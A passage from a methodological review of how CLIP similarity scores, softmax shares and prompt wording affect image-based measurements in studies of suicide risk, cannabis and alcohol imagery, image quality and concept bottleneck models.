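where *s̄* is the mean of the separate cosines. With 80 templates and *r* = 0.8, *L* is about 0.90, so a mean cosine of 0.25 becomes 0.279. Against a single-template query with a cosine of 0.25, the averaged query would have odds of 18 to 1, although the two match the picture equally well on average. Using the same templates for every query removes most of this advantage, but not all of it. A query whose versions agree more closely, with *r* = 0.9, would rise only to 0.263.

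Deka and colleagues argue that averaging can make the choices more consistent without making them better. They averaged the cosines for their six queries and chose the person with the highest mean. In the two photographs they show, a single query had found a person correctly, but the average moved the choice to a less specific region. Their explanation is that a region that fits one query very well and the others poorly can lose to one that fits all six moderately. This risk is real, but the evidence for it is thin, because they didn't score the choices against correct answers over the whole collection, and the average of "a woman", "a boy with a hat" and "people" doesn't describe anything in particular. Averaging templates around one label, as in the ImageNet test, is a different operation, and it did raise accuracy.

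Equal weights are a problem when some templates suit the pictures badly. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CARPRT*, describe an earlier solution called ZPE, which Allingham and colleagues introduced in 2023. ZPE needs a collection of pictures but no labels. For each template, it finds the highest cosine between each picture and any class, and averages these over the collection:

$$w_i \propto \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_{c}\; v_j \cdot t_{i,c}.$$

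Here *m* is the number of pictures, *v*ⱼ is the vector of picture *j*, and *t*ᵢ,꜀ is the text vector for class *c* in template *i*. Templates with high averages get more weight, and each template has the same weight for every class.

Dong and colleagues object that a template can suit one class and not another, as "an aerial view of" suits an airport but not an apple. As a first test, they used the true labels of a collection of flower photographs to calculate ZPE's weights separately for each kind of flower. The best weights differed between flowers, and accuracy improved on the classes they show. Their method, CARPRT, calculates separate weights for each class without labels. It assigns each picture to the class that scores highest in any template, then weights the templates for each class by their scores on the pictures assigned to it. CARPRT was consistently more accurate than plain averaging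 and ZPE on ten specialised collections and on ImageNet.

Both methods make the cosines themselves depend on the list, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to use the scores as measurements. ZPE's weights depend on the highest score over all the classes, so adding a class can change the weights and therefore every other class's text vector and cosine. In CARPRT, adding a class can also reassign some of the pictures that determined another class's weights. The weights also depend on the other pictures in the collection, so the same photograph can get a different cosine in a different study. Fixing the weights once and publishing them with the queries would prevent these changes.

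### When the wording makes little difference

In some experiments, wording hardly mattered. *Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Multimodal Models for Interpretable Predictions* (Chan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier that picks a few named concepts, one at a time, and predicts what a picture shows from the picture's scores on them. The scores were CLIP's cosines, shifted and rescaled to a standard range, with no softmax. For CIFAR-10, the researchers wrote each concept in four ways: by itself, or inside "An image of an object with", "An image of an small object with" or "A small image of an object with". The phrasing made little difference to the test accuracy of this classifier or of an ordinary neural network trained on all the concept scores together.

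Training the classifier explains much of this stability. For CIFAR-10, it received 128 or 204 different weighted sums of the image vector's 512 numbers, one for each entry in the concept list. If a new phrasing changes each sum a little, the classifier can learn new weights that recover nearly the same information.

Chan and colleagues tested whether the predictions stayed accurate. The weights may still change, and in an interpretable model they are the explanation. Suppose an outcome depends only on how sad a picture looks, and the query "a dark photo" measures only darkness. If the sadness query measures only sadness, a regression gives it a weight of 1 and darkness a weight of 0. If another wording measures sadness plus darkness, the regression makes the same predictions with weights of 1 and −1. A researcher using the first wording would report that darkness doesn't matter, while one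 using the second would report that it lowers the outcome.

A study of vibration sensors found that wording had even less effect. *Vision-Language Model-Based Phase-OTDR Event Classification* (2026) turned signals from an optical fibre into coloured pictures and classified them into six events, such as digging, walking or shaking. With 128 labelled examples of each event, four sets of queries, from simple names to long descriptions of what each event was not, gave accuracies between 96.74 and 96.82 per cent. The method compares a new picture with the stored examples, converts the similarities into a score for each event, and adds that score to the text logit. Before training adjusts the examples, the 128 for one event can raise its logit by as much as 64, equivalent to a difference of 0.64 in cosine similarity.

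Using text scores alone, without any labelled examples, CLIP put nearly every picture in the same category and got 16.67 per cent right, no better than guessing. The insensitivity to wording therefore shows that the labelled examples determined the category, not that the four sets of queries gave similar scores.

Colin and colleagues kept the wording fixed and changed the scoring model. Participants wrote short descriptions of what a visual feature seemed to represent, and CLIP measured how well each description matched nine image crops. The researchers then rescored all 4,470 descriptions with six other encoders. The new scores had rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.94 with the originals, and four of the six encoders closely reproduced the ranking of the vision models under study.

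Each of those scores is an average over nine crops, and each vision model's result is the median over hundreds of descriptions, so differences between encoders that affect single descriptions in different directions largely cancel. A correlation of 0.74 still leaves many individual descriptions in a different order, so comparing two groups of pictures may be safe even when comparing two individual pictures isn't. Averaging over many pictures would also reduce the effect of rewording, but only if δ varied randomly between pictures. A phrase that scores higher on every outdoor photograph would still shift the average of a person who posts mostly outdoor photographs.

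Calibration comes closer to testing the shares themselves. Levine and colleagues found that their best constant hardly changed with either the wording or the list. The same limit applies here, because two well-calibrated wordings can still give the same picture very different shares.

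## Studies that used the scores as measurements

Psychologists and public health researchers have used softmax shares to describe collections of pictures too large to rate by hand. For example, Badian, Ophir and colleagues (2024) tried to identify people at high risk of suicide from their Facebook images. They reported the work in *Social Media Images Can Predict Suicide Risk Using Interpretable Large Language-Vision Models*, the journal version of *A Picture May Be Worth a Thousand Lives*.

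### Facebook images and suicide risk

The participants were American workers on Amazon's MTurk, a website for small paid jobs. They shared a year of Facebook activity and completed the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which has six yes-or-no questions. Two are about suicidal thoughts of any kind, and the other four are about more concrete ones, such as having a method or a plan. Anyone who answered yes to any of those four counted as high-risk. After excluding careless respondents and people with fewer than 39 images, the researchers had 841 people and 177,220 images. Ninety-two of the people (10.9 per cent) were high-risk.

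The researchers wrote 24 queries and divided them into nine tasks:

| Task | Queries, in short | Images scored |
|---|---|---|
| Content | one person, people, an animal, an object, text | All |
| Brightness | dark, bright | All |
| Sentiment | negative feeling, positive feeling | All |
| Photographer | selfie, taken by someone else | One person |
| Emotion | sad person, happy person | One person |
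| Development | child, adult, old person | One person |
| Photographer | selfie, taken by someone else | Several people |
| Emotion | sad people, happy people | Several people |
| Relationship | family, friends, colleagues, couple | Several people |

CLIP applied a separate softmax to each task, so the shares within a task summed to 1. An image also went through the three tasks for one person if "an image of one person" had the highest share in the content task, or the three tasks for several people if "an image of people" did. Queries from tasks that didn't apply got a score of zero. The researchers averaged each of the 24 scores over all of a person's images and entered the averages into a logistic regression, which converts their weighted sum into a probability of high risk.

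Dividing the queries into tasks limits how many scores a change to the list can affect. Adding "a photo of neighbours" to the relationship task would lower the scores of "family" and "friends" but would not affect brightness. The content task is an exception because it decides which other tasks apply. If a new content query, such as "an image of food", scored highest for an image, that image would be removed from the later tasks, which could change up to 15 other features.

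Badian and colleagues argue for readable features partly because clinicians may refuse to rely on a model whose reasoning they can't follow. The features also let them test the interpersonal theory of suicide, which emphasises emotional state and relationships. Based on this theory, they expected pictures from people at risk to show more negative emotion and less belonging. They also tried queries for other risk factors, including drug abuse and psychiatric diagnoses, but according to the supplement, neither CLIP nor human experts could recognise these in the images.

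### How well the model predicted risk

The researchers trained the model on 634 people, tested it on the other 207, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. Their main measure was AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen high-risk person gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen person from the rest of the sample, so guessing gives 0.5. The mean AUC was 0.720 with the 24 query scores, 0.696 with CLIP's image vectors, and 0.623 with ResNet, an older image-recognition network. Badian and colleagues compare this with 50 years of earlier suicide research, in which AUCs were typically between 0.56 and 0.58.

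At the chosen decision threshold, the model flagged 51.5 per cent of the high-risk people. Of everyone it flagged, 29.5 per cent were at high risk. That is nearly three times the rate in the sample, so the pictures contain information about risk, but most of the flags were false alarms.

The paper gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.716 to 0.724 for the AUC, which is much too narrow to show how well the model would do on new people. The interval reflects only variation across 1,000 splits of the same 841 participants, so more splits would narrow it further without adding participants. A standard approximation for 92 high-risk people and 749 others gives a margin of about 0.06 on either side. The lead of 0.024 over CLIP's image vectors is also less certain than the reported *p* value of below 0.0001 suggests, because the test treats overlapping splits as independent.

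Even if the lead is real, it may have little to do with the theory behind the queries. An image vector has hundreds of entries, and each training set contained only about 70 high-risk people, so a regression on the vectors could easily fit chance patterns in the sample. Reducing each image to 24 numbers lowers that danger whatever the numbers represent. The study didn't include a comparison with 24 arbitrary queries, such as ones about furniture and weather, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

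### Ten images for choosing the wording

Badian and colleagues warn that phrasing affects the scores, so "a bright image" may get a different score from "the image is bright". To choose their wording, they took ten random images from the internet and tried alternatives until the results looked satisfactory. They did not use the Facebook images for this, to avoid fitting the wording to their own data.

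Ten images are enough to catch a phrase that fails badly, but a query set that misjudged one picture in ten would still have a 35 per cent chance of getting all ten right. The researchers didn't report human ratings of the Facebook images to check the scores against, or refit the risk model with another wording or list. A more thorough search is possible where ratings exist. In *CLIP knows image aesthetics*, Hentschel, Kobs and Hotho (2022) tested all 324 pairings of 27 positive and 12 negative adjectives on rated photographs. The best pair for sorting pictures into attractive and unattractive differed from the best pair for ranking them.

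### The feature table, reread as shares

A model can predict well even if its features have the wrong names. If the score for "a photo of a sad person" measured poor lighting, and high-risk people posted more badly lit pictures, the AUC would be the same. The claims about emotion and belonging therefore depend on a separate analysis, in which Badian and colleagues compared the average scores of the 92 high-risk people with those of the other 749.

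Seventeen of the 24 features differed significantly. Six of these were duplicates, one from each of the six two-option tasks (such as "sad" and "happy"), and the researchers removed them, which left 11. The shares in the longer tasks also depend on one another, though this is harder to see. The table below gives the published averages for two of these tasks, along with the remainders, which the paper doesn't report but which can be deduced from the averages.

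| Query | High-risk group | Everyone else | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a child" | 0.56 | 0.49 | +0.07 |
| "a photo of an old person" | 0.40 | 0.34 | +0.06 |
| "a photo of an adult" (implied) | 0.04 | 0.17 | −0.13 |
| "a photo of friends" | 0.27 | 0.23 | +0.04 |
| "a photo of a family" | 0.25 | 0.29 | −0.04 |
| colleagues and couple together (implied) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.00 |

The average scores for "friends" and "family" sum to 0.52 in both groups, so the high-risk group's score for "friends" is higher by as much as its score for "family" is lower. Badian and colleagues count the lower "family" score as support for their hypothesis about belonging, and the higher "friends" score as the one feature that went against it. Because the scores are shares, the two differences look like a single result, which is that pictures of several people scored more towards friends and less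 towards family in the high-risk group. That group was also younger (mean age 32.7 against 37.2) and the regression contained only image features, so the difference could partly reflect the stage of life at which people post pictures of a spouse and children.

In the age task, the implied share of "adult" in the high-risk group is only 0.04, a tenth of the share of "old person", although the participants' mean age was 36.7. It is hard to believe that so few of their pictures show working-age adults, even allowing for pictures of their children and parents. One possible reason is that "a photo of an adult" is an unnatural caption, since people who photograph a friend seldom mention that the friend is an adult. One of the article's sample pictures, a stock photo, shows a similar pattern, with 0.60 for "child", 0.29 for "old person" and 0.11 for "adult".

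The paper's suggestion that pictures of elderly people may be a sign of loneliness is hard to maintain when "adult" is left off the list. Dividing the average scores for "child" and "old person" by their sum gives "child" 0.58 in the high-risk group and 0.59 in the rest, and "old person" 0.42 and 0.41. These figures are approximate, because an average of ratios differs from a ratio of averages. They suggest, though, that the balance between children and old people was almost the same in both groups, and that both scores were higher in the high-risk group because "adult" scored lower.

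### Figures that don't fit together

This rereading assumes that the printed averages are ordinary shares that leave out the zeros for images to which a task didn't apply. The averages can't include those zeros. In the high-risk group, "child" and "old person" sum to 0.96, and "friends" and "family" sum to 0.52. If the zeros were included, at least 96 per cent of the images would have to show one person and at least 52 per cent would have to show several people. That is impossible, because no image can belong to both categories and the two percentages add up to 148.

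Leaving out the zeros creates a different problem. The implied gap of 0.13 for "adult" is larger than the gap for any feature in the table, but "adult" isn't among the 17 significant features. Six pairs and the five other features in the table account for all 17. The gap could have been insignificant only if "adult" varied enormously from person to person, but its standard deviation can't exceed the sum of those for "child" and "old person", about 0.28. Even with the least favourable rounding, the gap would then be at least three times its standard error. The researchers may have rescaled each feature before averaging, though they don't mention it. If they did, the columns needn't sum to 1 and the remainders are meaningless. The preprint by Badian and colleagues has the same averages, so the journal version doesn't resolve the question.

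The researchers then entered the 11 features into one logistic regression and found eight of them significant. The test statistic for each feature, called Wald's chi-squared, should equal the square of the coefficient divided by its standard error, and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5 per cent level. Eight of the 11 rows agree with this formula apart from rounding. The other three don't:

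| Query | Coefficient | Standard error | Printed statistic | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a child" | −0.161 | 0.0751 | 1.667 | 4.60 |
| "a photo of a family" | −0.036 | 0.0587 | 23.115 | 0.38 |
| "an image of people" | −0.031 | 0.0498 | 48.815 | 0.39 |

If the coefficients and standard errors are correct, "child" was significant and "family" and "people" were not. The paper cites those two features as evidence of a lack of relationships and belonging, so the regression would no longer support that part of the hypothesis, although the two groups' averages for these features would still differ. The table alone can't show which numbers are wrong.

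The evidence on emotion is mixed. As the researchers expected, high-risk people had higher averages for negative feeling (0.42 against 0.34), dark photos (0.50 against 0.41) and "a photo of a sad person" (0.47 against 0.41). But their average for "a photo of sad people" was lower (0.30 against 0.41), so their group pictures scored higher for happiness. To illustrate how interpretable the model is, Badian and colleagues say that risk rises with the number of images of sad people that someone uploads. In the regression, the coefficient for "sad people" was positive but far from significant.

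### Pets that scored as "human"

*Detecting Visual Triggers in Cannabis Imagery* (Lu, Yu and Reddy, 2024) contains a real case like the invented example of "human", "text", "fruit" and "pet". The study used 42,743 Facebook images from posts about edible cannabis products to test whether pictures of sweets, baked goods or fruit drew more reactions from users. The original list was "weed", "text", "candy", "bakery", "fruit", "human" and "others", and with it CLIP often gave a picture of a pet a high probability of being "human". The error disappeared when the researchers added "pet" to the list.

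The original list included "others", which was meant to cover everything else. Like "something else", it is just another text query, and few captions of pets contain the word. According to the appendix, the added query was "dog", because the collection contained many images of dogs, which had high similarity to "human". Adding the query lowers the softmax share of "human" but not its similarity to the image, so the fix works only if a softmax is applied before deciding whether an image shows a human.

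A researcher can't know in advance which queries are missing, so Lu and colleagues ran a captioning program on all their images, collected the common topics, and added the irrelevant or ambiguous ones to the list as part of "others". The list then covered things in the collection rather than things the researchers happened to think of, but a study of different images would get a different list and different shares.

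Adding "dog" could create the opposite error, because it also lowers the share of "human" on a picture of a person holding a dog. Both labels should apply to that picture, since the study allowed an image to have several labels or none. The study may have reduced this problem by scoring patches of each image as well as the whole and combining the results, because a patch containing only the person's face could still score high for "human".

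Lu and colleagues checked the scores against human judgement, which the suicide study did not do. Three students labelled a random sample of 1,049 images, with high agreement. The AUC was above 0.9 for almost every element on the list, and much lower without the patches. AUC is a suitable test because it is sensitive to changes in how images rank by one query's score. However, the researchers didn't publish AUCs for the list before and after the repair, so the size of the improvement is unknown. They also fine-tuned CLIP on the hand-labelled images, but didn't explain whether the AUCs come from the fine-tuned model or, if so, whether that model was tested on images it had been trained on.

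The check is also weaker for rare elements. In the final labels, "human" appears on 40.8 per cent of the images and "candy" on 0.5 per cent. The sample of 1,049 would therefore contain about five pictures of candy, too few for a reliable AUC. Yet candy was the only food element with a significant link to user engagement. The abstract also lists fruit and bakery, but in the regression table fruit is not significant (*p* = 0.079) and the coefficient for bakery is slightly negative.

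### Two lists for the same alcohol pictures

Bonela, Nibali and colleagues (2023), in *The promise of zero-shot learning for alcohol image detection*, scored the same 14,096 pictures with two lists, a comparison that the cannabis study left out. The first list had eight plain names, such as "Wine", "Champagne" and "Other". The second had two or three phrases for each type of drink, such as "photo of a person drinking wine" and "photo of wine on a table". It also replaced "Other" with phrases about things such as soft drinks, food, animals and buildings. The paper reports 38 of these replacement phrases, but its table shows 29. CLIP gave each picture the class of its best-matching phrase.

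| List | False alarms in 1,762 pictures without alcohol | Misses in 12,334 pictures with alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| Plain names | 346 (19.6%) | 450 (3.6%) |
| Descriptive phrases | 50 (2.8%) | 1,090 (8.8%) |

The longer list prevented most of the false alarms but more than doubled the misses. Bonela and colleagues explain the false alarms the same way as the pet problem, saying that a person drinking from a cola bottle may match "beer bottle" better than "other". They changed the wording and the number of phrases together, so their results can't be attributed to either change alone.

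In a study of how often people see alcohol online, the choice of list could change the estimate more than fourfold. Bonela and colleagues cite an estimate that about 2 per cent of social media posts contain alcohol. If the error rates in the table applied to such posts, the list of names would flag 21 per cent of them as containing alcohol, and the descriptive list 4.6 per cent. Both figures are too high because false alarms on posts without alcohol would outnumber the real cases.

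The researchers chose the descriptive phrases by testing them on 12,519 labelled pictures kept separate from the final test. With these phrases, CLIP correctly identified an average of 94.2 per cent of the pictures in each group (with and without alcohol), compared with 88.4 per cent with plain names. A network trained on about 165,000 labelled pictures reached 93.0 per cent. Zero-shot scoring required no labelled training set, but the researchers still needed thousands of labelled pictures to find out which phrases worked.

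### Newer measurement studies

Some researchers still use short lists in the same way. *Neurons++* (2026), a study that reconstructs what people were watching from their brain scans, uses CLIP to measure how much the reconstructed images resemble faces or places. For each category, it separately averages the image's cosine similarities with a set of matching prompts and with a set of competing prompts, then multiplies the two averages by 100 and applies a softmax.

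Averaging before the softmax makes the score less sensitive to a single competitor. Suppose the matching prompts have an average cosine of 0.24 and four competing prompts are each at 0.20, for a score of 0.982. Adding a fifth competitor at 0.30 would lower the score to 0.88. In an ordinary softmax over separate queries, the same competitor would reduce the score of a matching query at 0.24 to less than 0.003. But averaging also lets irrelevant prompts change the score. If the fifth competitor were at 0.10 instead, it would lower the competitors' average and raise the score to 0.998, while in an ordinary softmax it would have almost no effect.

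Studies often use a single wording without testing others. *TexSortML*, a 2026 study of sorting used clothes, reports that it scored each type of garment with one prompt in the form "a photo of a {category}" and tested no other wording. It did vary the list of choices, comparing all the garment types at once and also in a series of shorter lists, beginning with upper against lower garments.

Other researchers have replaced CLIP with models that can answer questions about a picture. In *Quantifying the human visual exposome with vision language models*, Rominger, Schwerdtfeger and colleagues (2026) asked 106 adults to photograph their surroundings and report how they felt up to seven times a day for a week. The open model LLaMA 4 then rated the 2,674 photographs for features such as greenery and daylight. The researchers prompted the model separately for each feature so the ratings would not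 influence one another, and averaged five runs. They later extended the method to 997 features drawn from published research.

The greenery ratings agreed with the participants' own, and people whose photographs were greener reported less chronic stress (a correlation of −0.21). Up to 33 per cent of the 997 features correlated significantly, and in the expected direction, with how people felt at the time, compared with about 2.5 per cent expected by chance. Rominger and colleagues repeated the greenery ratings with a second model, Qwen3 VL. The two models' ratings correlated at 0.83 to 0.89 for greenness, plants and natural scenery, but only at 0.66 for whether the photograph was taken indoors and 0.45 for daylight. Separate prompts therefore remove the effect of the list, but the ratings can still depend heavily on the model.

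Raw cosines don't depend on the other queries in the list either, but they can be poor measurements for other reasons. *Predicting individual food valuation via vision-language embedding model*, a 2025 psychology study, compared CLIP's cosines with people's ratings of food pictures. The cosine with "This is my favorite food" had a correlation of 0.17 with how much people liked the food. The correlations were 0.22 for "This is a tasty food" and 0.33 for "This is a healthy food".

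Researchers also write prompts to measure places from street-view images. Huang, Wang and Cong (2024), in *Zero-shot urban function inference with street view images*, used CLIP to infer what different parts of a city are used for. *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception* (2025) used question-answering models to label streets as safe or unsafe. For each prompt, the researchers calculated how much a city's percentage of "unsafe" images differed from the percentage under a neutral prompt, and how many images kept the same label. The second measure can reveal label changes that cancel out in the city's percentage.

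## Scoring each query without the rest of the list

Instead of applying a softmax, a researcher can use each cosine similarity as a feature directly, compare it with the same query's cosines on other images, or compare it with the image's cosines for a few fixed phrases. Some newer models give a separate probability for each pair of image and text. With any of these methods, adding "dog" to the list doesn't change the score for "sad". Rewording a query still changes its score, because all of these scores start from the cosine. Each method also depends on something other than the list, such as the comparison images or the fixed phrases.

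### Raw cosines

The raw cosine between a picture and a query doesn't depend on the rest of the list, but it can be misleading when used to compare pictures. Wang, Zhan and colleagues show this in *Towards Alleviating Text-to-Image Retrieval Hallucination for CLIP in Zero-shot Learning* (2024), using 100 pictures of dogs and 100 of people. CLIP chose correctly between "dog" and "person" 99.5 per cent of the time, but on the cosine for "person" alone, many pictures of dogs scored higher than many pictures of people.

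Two invented pictures show how this can happen:

| | Cosine with "person" | Cosine with "dog" | Share of "person" on a list of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of a dog | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Picture of a person | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.98 |

The dog picture has a higher average cosine than the other picture, so it also gets the higher score for "person". Softmax cancels differences in this average, but raw cosines retain them. Using cosines instead of softmax shares therefore makes an image's score for one query independent of the other queries, but sensitive to anything that raises all of the image's cosines together.

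Raw cosines can also be poor evidence that something is in the picture. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues tested this in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). They chose concepts typical of one class and absent from another, such as parts of an animal or a building. For each concept they drew three random sets of images: the first class with the concept visible, the first class without it, and the second class. They repeated the draw ten times and compared the average scores, which are about 100 times the cosine.

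| Images | First class, concept visible | First class, concept not visible | Second class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monuments | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 |
| Birds | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 |

The failure rate is the fraction of comparisons in which the images without the concept had the higher average. Guessing would give 0.50, so the scores for bird parts contained no usable information about whether the part was visible. The scores did separate the two classes, by almost three points for the birds and more than four for ImageNet. The score for "tail" therefore indicates that the picture shows the kind of animal that has a tail.

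These comparisons use averages of many images. Averaging removes noise, so the failure rate for two single pictures would probably be even closer to 0.50. But parts are a hard case, since they nearly always appear with the whole animal or building and captions seldom mention them, so the result doesn't mean that CLIP is equally poor at detecting whole objects.

The table also shows that no single cut-off suits every query. Architectural concepts averaged 16.71 on buildings that lacked them, while bird parts averaged only 15.58 on birds that showed them. Even within one collection, a cut-off can work badly. In *BiCLIP*, Mantini and Shah (2026) plotted the angles between image and text vectors for photographs of textures, and the curves for matching and non-matching pairs shared 0.539 of their area. If half of the pairs were matches, even the best rule based on the angle would be wrong about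 27 per cent of the time.

*Transductive Zero-Shot and Few-Shot CLIP* (Martin, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared cosines and softmax shares as features. In each test, a program sorted 75 unlabelled images into clusters and matched the clusters to class names. The shares came from a softmax over all the class names in the collection, with a scale factor of 30. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly, averaged over 11 collections.

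| Clustering method | Cosines | Softmax shares |
|---|---|---|
| Soft K-means | 28.2 | 30.3 |
| Gaussian mixture | 34.9 | 49.7 |

Shares did better with both methods, although ordinary CLIP classification, without any clustering, reached 58.5 per cent. The 14.8-point gap may arise because this Gaussian mixture treats the features as unrelated within a cluster, whereas an image's general level raises or lowers all its cosines together. Subtracting each image's mean cosine would have tested this explanation, but Martin and colleagues didn't try it.

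The task also suited the softmax, since every picture belonged to exactly one class and that class was on the list. The cosines might do better in a regression than they did here. A regression can give some queries positive weights and others negative ones, which cancels the general level if it doesn't help predict the outcome.

### Rescaling each query over a set of images

Concept bottleneck models often put the queries on a common scale. One way is the z-score,

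$$z_i = \frac{s_i - m_i}{d_i},$$

where *s*ᵢ is the picture's cosine with query *i*, and *m*ᵢ and *d*ᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that query's cosines over a collection of images. Another, which *CHOQOLATE* uses, is min-max scaling: subtract the query's lowest cosine in the collection and divide by the distance from the lowest to the highest.

Both methods make a typical "tail" score comparable with a typical "sad" score. They don't change the order of the images on any query, so the dog in the earlier example still outranks the person on "person". They also don't change the correlations between queries. The model in Kazmierczak and colleagues' *CHOQOLATE* learns to merge correlated concepts, such as "hair", "muzzle" and "tail", into eight groups instead of trying to separate them. It makes its predictions from the groups.

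In an ordinary regression, rescaling changes the units of the coefficients but not the predictions. In ridge regression it can change the predictions too.

The rescaled score depends on the other images in the collection. Suppose a picture has a cosine of 0.24 with "a photo of a sad person". In a collection of holiday photographs with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.02, its z-score is +2. In a collection of funeral photographs with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.01, it is −1. Average scores from two studies that each standardise on their own images therefore aren't comparable, and the average over all the images in a study is always zero.

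Min-max scaling is more fragile because it depends on just two images per query. If a query's cosines range from 0.15 to 0.25, an image at 0.25 gets a score of 1. Adding one image at 0.32 would lower that score to 0.59. Researchers can avoid these changes by fixing the constants on one reference collection and publishing them with the queries, although new images may then score below 0 or above 1.

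Rescaling can also happen during training. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) train a small network to reproduce CLIP's logits for a list of concepts. For each concept, they normalise and cube the scores of all the images in a training batch, then compare the result with the network's own scores, processed the same way. Cubing turns a threefold difference into a 27-fold one, so the images that match a concept best have the most influence on the comparison. Scores for other concepts don't affect it.

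A classifier that predicts well from such scores may still be using them as evidence of something other than the named concept. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, trained classifiers on human annotations of the features in each of the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues had used. The best classifier identified the species in only 37.5 per cent of cases. Concept bottleneck models commonly exceed 70 per cent on the same birds, so their concept scores must contain information about the species beyond those annotations.

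Much of the information in a concept score comes from elsewhere in the picture. When Saralajew and colleagues restricted the image network to small patches, the accuracy they could recover from the concept scores fell from 72 to 43 per cent. Even then, the scores for body, wing and tail concepts often relied on the head. These models learned from labelled concepts, so the figures don't apply directly to CLIP's cosines. But the finding agrees with the presence test, in which CLIP's scores for bird parts followed the class rather than the visible part.

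### Opposite pairs

A researcher can cancel an image's general level without a long list by comparing the query with a single opposite. On a list of two, dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the first exponential gives

$$p = \frac{e^{\alpha s_1}}{e^{\alpha s_1}+e^{\alpha s_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(s_1-s_2)}} = \sigma\big(\alpha(s_1-s_2)\big),$$

where σ is the sigmoid. The score depends only on the pair's log-ratio, so no other query affects it.

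*Exploring CLIP for Assessing the Look and Feel of Images* (2022) uses this method to rate photographs, with "Good photo." against "Bad photo." as the standard pair. These ratings agreed better with human judgements than those from "High quality" against "Low quality" or "High definition" against "Low definition". The template around the adjectives also had a significant effect.

The choice of opposite matters as much as the wording of the query. Suppose a portrait has cosines of 0.24 with "sad", 0.21 with "happy" and 0.235 with "calm". Its score for "sad" is 0.95 against "happy" but 0.62 against "calm". A paper that uses such a score should name both phrases, for example "sad as opposed to happy", because the score could be higher due to a closer match with "sad" or a weaker match with "happy".

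*Interpretable Image Quality Assessment via CLIP with Multiple Antonym-Prompt Pairs* (2023) argues that a single good/bad prompt pair can't explain why a photograph is good. It uses three pairs, one each for sharpness, noise and brightness. The sharpness pair is "This is a good photo because it is sharp" and "This is a bad photo because it is blurred". Each pair has its own softmax, so adding a fourth pair would leave the first three scores unchanged.

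However, all three pairs contrast "good" with "bad", so a photograph that CLIP associates with "good" for some other reason, such as an attractive subject, could score higher on all three. Pairs that differ only in the property of interest, such as "a sharp photo" and "a blurred photo", would avoid this overlap.

The sigmoid also compresses large differences, which affects averages. At a scale factor of 100, a cosine gap of 0.05 gives a score of 0.993 and a gap of 0.10 gives 0.99995. Suppose a person has two pictures, with gaps of 0.10 and −0.02 between "sad" and "happy". The average sigmoid score is 0.56, which looks almost neutral, while the average gap is 0.04, which corresponds to a score of 0.98. The two pictures have nearly equal influence on the average score, but the picture with the larger gap dominates the average gap. Both methods are valid, but the choice can change a study's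 results, so researchers should make it before they look at the outcome.

Softmax scores over a pair of phrases can't distinguish a picture that fits both phrases from one that fits neither. If the phrases are "a happy face" and "a sad face", a picture of a face that looks both happy and sad may score 0.5 on each, and so may a picture of a parked car.

### Fixed reference phrases

Comparing each query with phrases that could describe almost anything partly solves this problem. *LERF* (2023) uses the idea in three-dimensional models of rooms and objects, where a user types a phrase and sees which parts of the scene match it. *SparseLGS* (2024), which adapts the method, lists its reference phrases as "object", "things", "stuff" and "texture". For each query, the computer runs a separate two-option softmax against each reference phrase and keeps the lowest result:

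$$\text{relevancy} = \min_k\, \sigma(\ell_q - \ell_k) = \sigma\big(\ell_q - \max_k \ell_k\big).$$

Here ℓ*q* is the query's logit and ℓ*ₖ* is the logit of reference phrase *k*. The second form shows that only the best-fitting reference phrase affects the score. A score of 0.5 means that the query fits exactly as well as that phrase, so *LERF* starts its colour scale at 50 per cent.

If a picture of a person holding a dog has cosines of 0.25 with "person", 0.26 with "dog" and 0.22 with the closest reference phrase, "person" scores 0.95 and "dog" scores 0.98. In a softmax over just these two queries, they would score 0.27 and 0.73. Reference phrases allow several queries to score high on the same picture, as the Hugging Face user with the cat and the dog wanted. *LERF* gives a real example, a toy elephant that stands out for three queries, including "cartoon" and "bath toy".

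The scores now depend on the reference phrases. Adding another phrase can lower a score or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. A close-up of a brick wall may match "texture" so well that its scores for everything else fall. The scale factor also affects the scores, but not the order of pictures on a query. The formula printed in *SparseLGS* doesn't include one, and without it the 0.95 for "person" would be 0.507.

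Wang and colleagues use a much larger set of 180 reference phrases to deal with the overlap between dogs and people. The phrases are the 80 class names of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and the 100 of CIFAR-100. Their printed formula adds up the reference logits before taking the exponential, which would make practically every score zero. They describe the calculation as similar to a softmax, so they presumably meant to add up the exponentials:

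$$\frac{e^{\ell_q}}{e^{\ell_q} + \sum_k e^{\ell_k}} .$$

They tested the method on descriptions such as "piece of broccoli at far right", for which the model has to find the right region of a photograph. The model ranks several regions by their score on one query, much as a researcher ranks pictures by "sad". Correcting for each region's general level raised accuracy on the validation pictures of two collections, from 50.5 to 60.9 per cent and from 52.1 to 59.8. On a third collection, with longer descriptions, accuracy fell slightly, from 68.1 to 67.7.

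Accuracy depended on the choice of phrases. When the researchers added the 101 class names from a third collection, Caltech-101, accuracy fell by about 1 point on two of the test collections and by 8 points on the other.

A long reference set of object names also brings back the problem with pets. If "dog" is a reference phrase, the person holding a dog gets at most 0.27 for "person". COCO's class names also include "person", which lowers the maximum to 0.21. Phrases such as "object" and "stuff" are less likely to cause this problem because they don't name anything specific. With either kind of set, though, the references are the same for every query, so adding a new query doesn't change the existing scores. Other researchers can also reuse the same references.

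### Models trained on one pair at a time

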